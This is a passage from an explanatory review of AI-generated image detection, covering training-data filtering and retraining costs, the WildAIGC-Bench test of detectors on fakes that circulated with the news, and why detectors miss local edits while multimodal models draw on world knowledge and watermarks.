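Dropping almost nine tenths of the images raised accuracy by 3.2 points. The table supports the claim that the detector did not need most of the images, which is more modest than Tasnim and colleagues' conclusion that diversity matters more than quantity. Accuracy rises and falls as the set grows, and the limit of 0.8 is the best of six on a test set that also appears in their main results. They did not compare against 19,000 images chosen at random, so the gain could come from size or chance as much as from variety. With DINOv2-Large in place of CLIP's largest network, accuracy stayed between 79.2% and 82.2% at every size.

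CLIP may also be a poor tool for finding redundant images, since it may flag two pictures of the same dog from different generators as near-duplicates even though the generators leave different traces. Lee and colleagues did compare selected images with random ones and found a small gain from selection.

Filtering reduces the total computing for training by more than 85%, including the work of filtering itself, though the reduction is modest in absolute terms. Filtering needs one pass of all 180,000 images through CLIP, about as much work as training on 60,000. Ten training passes then cover 190,000 images instead of 1.8 million. Tasnim and colleagues used eight graphics cards with 48 GB of memory each but do not say for how long. Filtering does not reduce the computing needed to generate the images, which is greater, because it only discards images that already exist. Choosing generators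 from small samples, as Lee and colleagues did, reduces the computing for both generation and training.

### Retraining when new generators appear

Wang and colleagues removed one older dataset, FaceForensics++, from ScaleDF, which had contributed one real source and four forgery methods. Although 84 methods remained, average AUC fell from 88.6% to 86.9%. Almost all of the decline came from older benchmarks, and on one of them AUC fell from 91.5% to 86.8%. Wang and colleagues infer that a detector trained on many methods may still fail on a very different one that appears later.

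Suppose one such method appears every month. ScaleDF's figures allow a rough yearly budget, in GPU-hours.

| How the detector gets updated | Making images, per month | Training, per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set of new images, retrain from the start | 225 | 160 | 4,600 |
| A tenth of the new images, retrain from the start | 22 | 160 | 2,200 |
| A tenth of the new images, continue training with 5% of the old data | 22 | 8 | 370 |

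The last row uses the 5% figure from the work on fact-checking images. Nobody has tried 5% on ScaleDF, and small losses could add up over twelve updates. Commercial generators also change the calculation, because a developer either pays their owners per image or collects images from their users.

*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), by the GuangJian Team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a more continuous process. Its detector covers documents, faces, edited photographs and fully generated images. After each round of training, experts review its mistakes, and an AI agent identifies missing kinds of forgery, chooses generators and makes new examples for the next round. When a new image model comes out, the agent also uses it to make training images. The training set grew from 2 million examples to 12.5 million, nearly half of them private, which few other developers could match.

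Adding data indiscriminately still did harm in one of the team's tests, where including ScaleDF's 14 million images lowered the detector's AUC on face forgeries by 4.9% in relative terms. Every update therefore needs testing on old material as well as new, but images from new generators may be scarce. The team's test set for GPT-Image-2, a recent OpenAI model, has 71 images, so a detector that got 90% of them right could have a true accuracy anywhere from the low 80s to the high 90s.

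## A test on fakes that circulated with the news: WildAIGC-Bench

Most collections of posted AI images depend on people who openly share them as AI-made, but fakes passed off as news photographs carry no such label. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues released WildAIGC-Bench, a set of AI images they traced through news reports and fact-checks, and tested 24 detectors and general-purpose models on it. Two detectors trained on in-the-wild collections averaged 92.34% and 95.00% balanced accuracy on eight other benchmarks, but 55.94% and 60.55% on WildAIGC-Bench.

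### Evidence for every label

Language models (GPT, Gemini and Qwen) search news outlets, fact-checking sites and related social posts for candidate images on a schedule. GPT screens these and drafts a record for each, with the image's source page, the claim it accompanied and the evidence that AI made or altered it. Human reviewers check the evidence and decide which images to include.

The evidence can be a creator's admission, the original photograph behind an edit, a visible generator mark or a published investigation, but it has to concern the image itself. A genuine photograph with a false date does not count as an AI image, even if it supports a false story. The reviewers also reject duplicates, uncertain cases and obviously stylised artwork. Nobody used a detector to choose images, so the selection does not favour fakes that are easy or hard for detectors to identify.

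The benchmark has 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images from 487 pages on 162 websites, and 638 real photographs of similar subjects from 89 pages on 34 websites. Public affairs and conflict form the largest group in both classes. One edit removed two parked vehicles from a photograph, which somebody then submitted as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. The AI images also include openly disclosed work, such as a fashion campaign by the clothing company Mango. The benchmark keeps screenshots and compressed files as the team found them, and adds a cropped version where text or buttons surround the picture. The scores below are for the cropped versions unless stated otherwise.

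### What the two PE detectors trained on

Yu and colleagues built the two detectors, PE-336 and PE-518, from Perception Encoder, the network that did well on Chameleon with only a linear layer on top. They fine-tuned all its weights and augmented the training images with blur, noise, colour changes and compression. The number in each detector's name is the width in pixels of its square input.

The training data came from WildFake, So-Fake-Set and WildRF. WildFake, which is partly a lab benchmark, supplies about 2.9 million images. So-Fake-Set has about 2 million, and Huang, Li and colleagues (*So-Fake*, 2025) built it from public photograph collections and the output of 30 generation and editing models. Only WildRF consists entirely of posted images, and *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* puts its size at 5,300, about one in a thousand of the images in the three collections. Results for the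 PE detectors therefore reflect training on large, varied data that includes some posted images.

WildRF is also one of the eight benchmarks in the average. PE-518 scored 99.35% on it, but leaving it out lowers the average only from 95.0% to 94.4%. A wider problem is that the benchmarks share sources with one another and with the training data. Li and colleagues took AIGIBench's posted images from the platforms that WildRF covers and from the art sites that supplied Chameleon. One of those art sites also supplied part of WildFake. SynthWildX and part of ITW-SM come from X, which WildRF covers too. High scores on all of these are therefore weaker evidence than high scores on eight unrelated tests would be.

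### Where the accuracy went

For each of the ten visual detectors, the table compares average results on the eight benchmarks with results on WildAIGC-Bench, in per cent. Detectors with the largest falls in balanced accuracy come first.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-336 | 92.3 → 55.9 | 89.3 → 20.5 | 4.6 → 8.6 | 97.5 → 52.1 |
| PE-518 | 95.0 → 60.6 | 92.7 → 22.8 | 2.7 → 1.7 | 98.6 → 56.6 |
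| OmniAID | 90.9 → 62.5 | 85.8 → 30.8 | 3.9 → 5.8 | 96.8 → 72.1 |
| PGC | 76.2 → 50.5 | 65.2 → 15.5 | 12.8 → 14.6 | 83.8 → 46.3 |
| DDA | 85.1 → 64.6 | 79.8 → 37.7 | 9.5 → 8.5 | 92.1 → 69.3 |
| B-Free | 86.9 → 66.6 | 79.9 → 36.3 | 6.1 → 3.1 | 92.3 → 74.7 |
| Co-SPY | 71.1 → 53.5 | 62.2 → 33.5 | 20.1 → 26.5 | 78.9 → 53.8 |
| AIDE | 69.8 → 54.5 | 52.6 → 21.3 | 13.1 → 12.4 | 77.9 → 59.9 |
| DRCT | 69.0 → 57.8 | 50.8 → 29.7 | 12.8 → 14.1 | 75.4 → 66.0 |
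| Effort | 58.9 → 53.7 | 60.0 → 28.0 | 42.1 → 20.7 | 64.7 → 57.4 |

Almost all of the loss is in recall. All ten detectors missed more than 60% of the AI images, although five of them, including PE-518, flagged a smaller share of photographs than they had elsewhere.

A badly placed threshold is only part of the cause, because the ranking collapsed too. PE-518's AUC was 56.6%, and the published figures show roughly how it ranked the images it missed. The 22.8% of AI images that it caught scored above nearly every photograph, so they account for about 22.6 points of the AUC. The other 34 points come from the 77.2% that it missed, so a missed AI image outscored a random photograph only about 34/77.2 = 44% of the time. PE-518 therefore tended to score these fakes as slightly more real than photographs, and lowering the threshold would flag photographs faster than fakes. For B-Free the same calculation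 gives about 61%, so a lower threshold would help a little.

B-Free and DDA, which were trained on photographs paired with AI versions from a single generator, did better here than the PE detectors despite scoring lower elsewhere. Detectors that start higher have further to fall, so a fairer comparison is the share of its lead over random guessing that each one kept. B-Free kept 45% and DDA 42%, against 23% for PE-518 and 14% for PE-336. The older DRCT and Effort also kept about 41% of their leads, which were small to begin with.

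This doesn't prove that paired data beats large collections, because the detectors also differ in their networks and in how they process images. B-Free takes five crops at or near full resolution and DDA takes one, while the PE detectors resize the whole picture to a square, which destroys fine traces in large files. The PE detectors' encoder is probably not the weak point, because Lee and colleagues found that a larger Perception Encoder separated real from AI images more clearly than the other encoders they compared. But the AI images in that study were whole pictures made from text prompts, so the result doesn't show how well the encoder picks up small edits.

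OmniAID had the third-largest fall, and its training data is more recent. *OmniAID* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Mirage-Train, a set of 2.6 million images that includes output from generators up to 2025 and AI images from the open web and creation platforms. The detector uses one small set of weights for each kind of subject, such as people or anime, and another for generator traces. The copy that Yu and colleagues ran has six of these sets of weights, which matches the version trained on Mirage-Train. Training on Mirage-Train instead of one part of GenImage had raised accuracy on Chameleon from 77.4% to 91.4%. Three detectors with large and partly online training sets had the best averages on the eight benchmarks, but all three did worse than B-Free and DDA on WildAIGC-Bench.

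### Edits, realism and repeated sharing

Yu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a combination of local edits, photographic realism and damage from sharing. The PE detectors had handled the last two separately. PE-518 scored 90.9% on Chameleon, which tests realism, and 90.7% on RRDataset, which tests the effects of sharing. B-Free scored only 71.9% on RRDataset but still beat PE-518 on WildAIGC-Bench. Unfamiliar generators alone do not explain the result either, because PE-518 caught 99.97% of the images in EvalGEN, a set from newer kinds of generator.

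The evidence on edits is more direct. The team found the original photographs for 20 of the edited images and counted a pair as correct only if a detector flagged the edit and accepted the original. Most of the 24 systems accepted both images in 17 of the 20 pairs. No system got the picture with the missing vehicles right. The table shows the results for the four detectors that matter most here.

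| Detector | Both images correct | Edit scored above its original |
|---|---|---|
| PE-336 | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| PE-518 | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| B-Free | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| DDA | 5 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Coin tosses would put the edit first in about 10 of the 20 pairs, so the PE detectors' scores show no sign of the edits. Even DDA's 14 could be luck, since coin tosses would give 14 or more about 6% of the time.

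A lack of edited training images does not explain this, since about a third of So-Fake-Set, some 650,000 images, consists of photographs with one region redrawn by AI. Half of those regions cover less than about 7% of the picture. But three inpainting models made all the edits, and Huang and colleagues saved all the edited images as PNG files, while two thirds of the real images are JPEGs. A detector trained on this set could learn to recognise the file format or the traits of those three models. The compression that Yu and colleagues added during training should have weakened the format clue. Huang and colleagues also report that making the files uniform lowered their own detector's balanced accuracy by only 1.7 points.

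*DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a test on more and newer edits, gave similar results. It ran 17 detectors on photographs in which recent models had removed, replaced or filled in something. On edits by the model FLUX-Fill, 15 of the 17 scored between 45% and 55%, close to guessing. B-Free was one of the two exceptions, with 62.4% on randomly placed rectangles and 64.0% on whole objects. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the inpainted images in its training set may have helped. Across all the editing tools, B-Free averaged 61.7%, OmniAID 63.9% and DDA 66.9%, each within five points of its WildAIGC-Bench score.

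DailyBench also contains wholly generated images from seven recent models, and these can be just as hard to detect. B-Free caught fewer than 1% of those from Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2. Jiang and colleagues then retrained the detectors on photographs and images from a newer generator, Qwen-Image. B-Free's score on generated images rose from 52.7% to 91.8%, but its score on edits barely changed, from 61.7% to 62.2%. Retraining also made B-Free much worse on SynthWildX, where it scored about 52%, compared with above 95% for the released version.

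Detectors missed wholly generated scenes in WildAIGC-Bench as well as edited images. Sixteen of the 24 systems accepted an invented aerial view of a hurricane-damaged hospital in Jamaica as real, and the same number accepted the Mango picture. Yu and colleagues do not report recall separately for generated and edited images, so readers cannot tell how much of the 70-point drop in PE-518's recall comes from edits.

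The label also covers AI enhancement, which most detectors are not trained to detect. One example is a sharpened version of low-resolution footage, to which AI had added facial details that the recording did not show. Twenty-three of the 24 systems classified it as real. Parts of such an image do come from a camera, and a detector trained on wholly generated pictures has had little training in flagging it.

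One untested remedy is to train on the same kind of material, such as the fact-check images in *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection*. Of that study's test sets, Deepfake-Eval is the most similar to WildAIGC-Bench. On Deepfake-Eval, training on the fact-check images raised RINE's AUC from 84.6% to 86.6%. Adding newly generated images raised SPAI's accuracy from 71.5% to 82.3%, but its AUC only from 88.7% to 90.1%. Both AUC gains are modest. Neither updated detector was among the ten that Yu and colleagues ran. Before testing them on WildAIGC-Bench, researchers would have to remove any images it shares with the training data, because both collections draw on fact-checks.

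### Models that know the news

The other 14 systems take text as well as images. Eight are general-purpose multimodal models, and six are specialists adapted to detect fakes and explain the verdict. Each general-purpose model received one image, without the source page, and a request for a verdict with a short reason. The table gives group averages in per cent.

| Group | Balanced accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
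|---|---|---|---|
| 10 visual detectors | 58.0 | 27.6 | 11.6 |
| 6 specialist multimodal models | 60.4 | 38.7 | 17.8 |
| 8 general-purpose multimodal models | 73.1 | 51.9 | 5.6 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash came first with 79.2%, followed by Kimi K3 with 77.1%. Qwen 3.6, the weakest of the eight, had 67.6%, one point more than B-Free.

Part of this advantage comes from knowledge of the world rather than from generation traces. Kimi K3's explanation for flagging a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire included the fact that the sign had survived the January 2025 fires. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the same picture because the light and terrain looked right. Other answers relied on the layout of Disney World or the anatomy of an octopus. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the images may also have been in the models' training data. Fact-checkers had already published many of them, so a model may have memorised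 the verdict, which would not help it detect a new fake.

The team compared 126 of the AI images as posted with crops of the picture alone to test how much the surroundings helped. Cropping raised mean recall on these images by 5.0 points for the visual detectors and 4.6 for the specialists, but lowered it by 12.8 for the general-purpose models. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall fell from 61.9% to 34.1%. To find out why, the team sorted the images by what the crop had removed.

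| What the crop removed | Images | Change in general-purpose models' recall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A generator's mark or AI label | 25 | −23.0 |
| Text describing the claim | 44 | −10.8 |
| Both | 12 | −44.8 |
| Neither | 35 | +1.1 |

The remaining ten images were unclear. One post claimed that two cricketers had celebrated together at the 2026 final. GPT-5.6 Sol questioned this when the caption was visible, but accepted the same pictures as real without it. A watermark is legitimate evidence, but anyone can crop it out as easily as the researchers did. Even on the cropped images, the general-purpose models caught more than the visual detectors did, so watermarks and captions do not explain their whole lead.

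The visual detectors gained for a simpler reason. PE-518 shrinks the entire file to a fixed size, so a picture inside a screenshot reaches the network as a small patch. It caught 13 of the 126 images as posted, 16 with everything around the picture blurred, and 18 after cropping. Removing the distracting surroundings and enlarging the picture each helped a little, but PE-518 still missed most of the images.

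Visual detectors and general-purpose models make different mistakes. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 AI images that all ten visual detectors missed, and B-Free caught 79 of Gemini's 240 misses. Flagging an image whenever either Gemini or B-Free did would raise recall to 439 of 600, or 73%. At most 30 of the 638 photographs would trigger a false alarm, so balanced accuracy would be at least 84%, against 79% for Gemini alone. But only 35 of the 80 pairs of a visual detector and a general-purpose model beat the general-purpose model alone, because the false alarms add up too. For 96 of the AI images, at least three quarters of the systems in each of the three groups answered "real", and all 24 systems did so for eight of these.

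### A small and traceable sample

With about 600 images in each class, small differences between detectors mean little. Yu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the source pages to estimate 95% intervals, which are 64.2% to 69.1% for B-Free, 61.9% to 67.2% for DDA and 58.4% to 62.7% for PE-518. B-Free's lead over PE-518 is therefore fairly secure, and DDA's lead over PE-518 is less secure. Giving every source page equal weight lowers all three scores by one to three points but doesn't change their order. The 20 edited pairs are too few to rank the detectors, but a detector that averages 95% elsewhere is unlikely to score zero out of 20 by chance.

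The set includes only fakes that somebody exposed and documented, so it misses those that nobody questioned and those that fact-checkers suspected but could not prove. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the scores. Undetected fakes may be better made, but crude ones may also go unchecked because nobody takes them seriously. The method also favours stories on web pages that GPT, Gemini and Qwen can search, and the benchmark then tests later versions of the same model families.

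The sources are concentrated, especially for the photographs. The fact-checking site Lead Stories supplied 131 of the 600 AI images, and five sites supplied 46%. Five news organisations supplied 565 of the 638 photographs (89%), with 378 from the Australian and American ABCs. Press photographs come from good cameras and have rarely passed through a messaging app, while many of the AI images are copies of copies. This difference could affect recall, since lab-trained detectors often treat compression as a sign of a real photograph. It also makes the false-positive rates a doubtful guide to performance on social media. PE-518 flagged 1.7% of these photographs, but 5.8% of those in ITW-SM, which come from social platforms.
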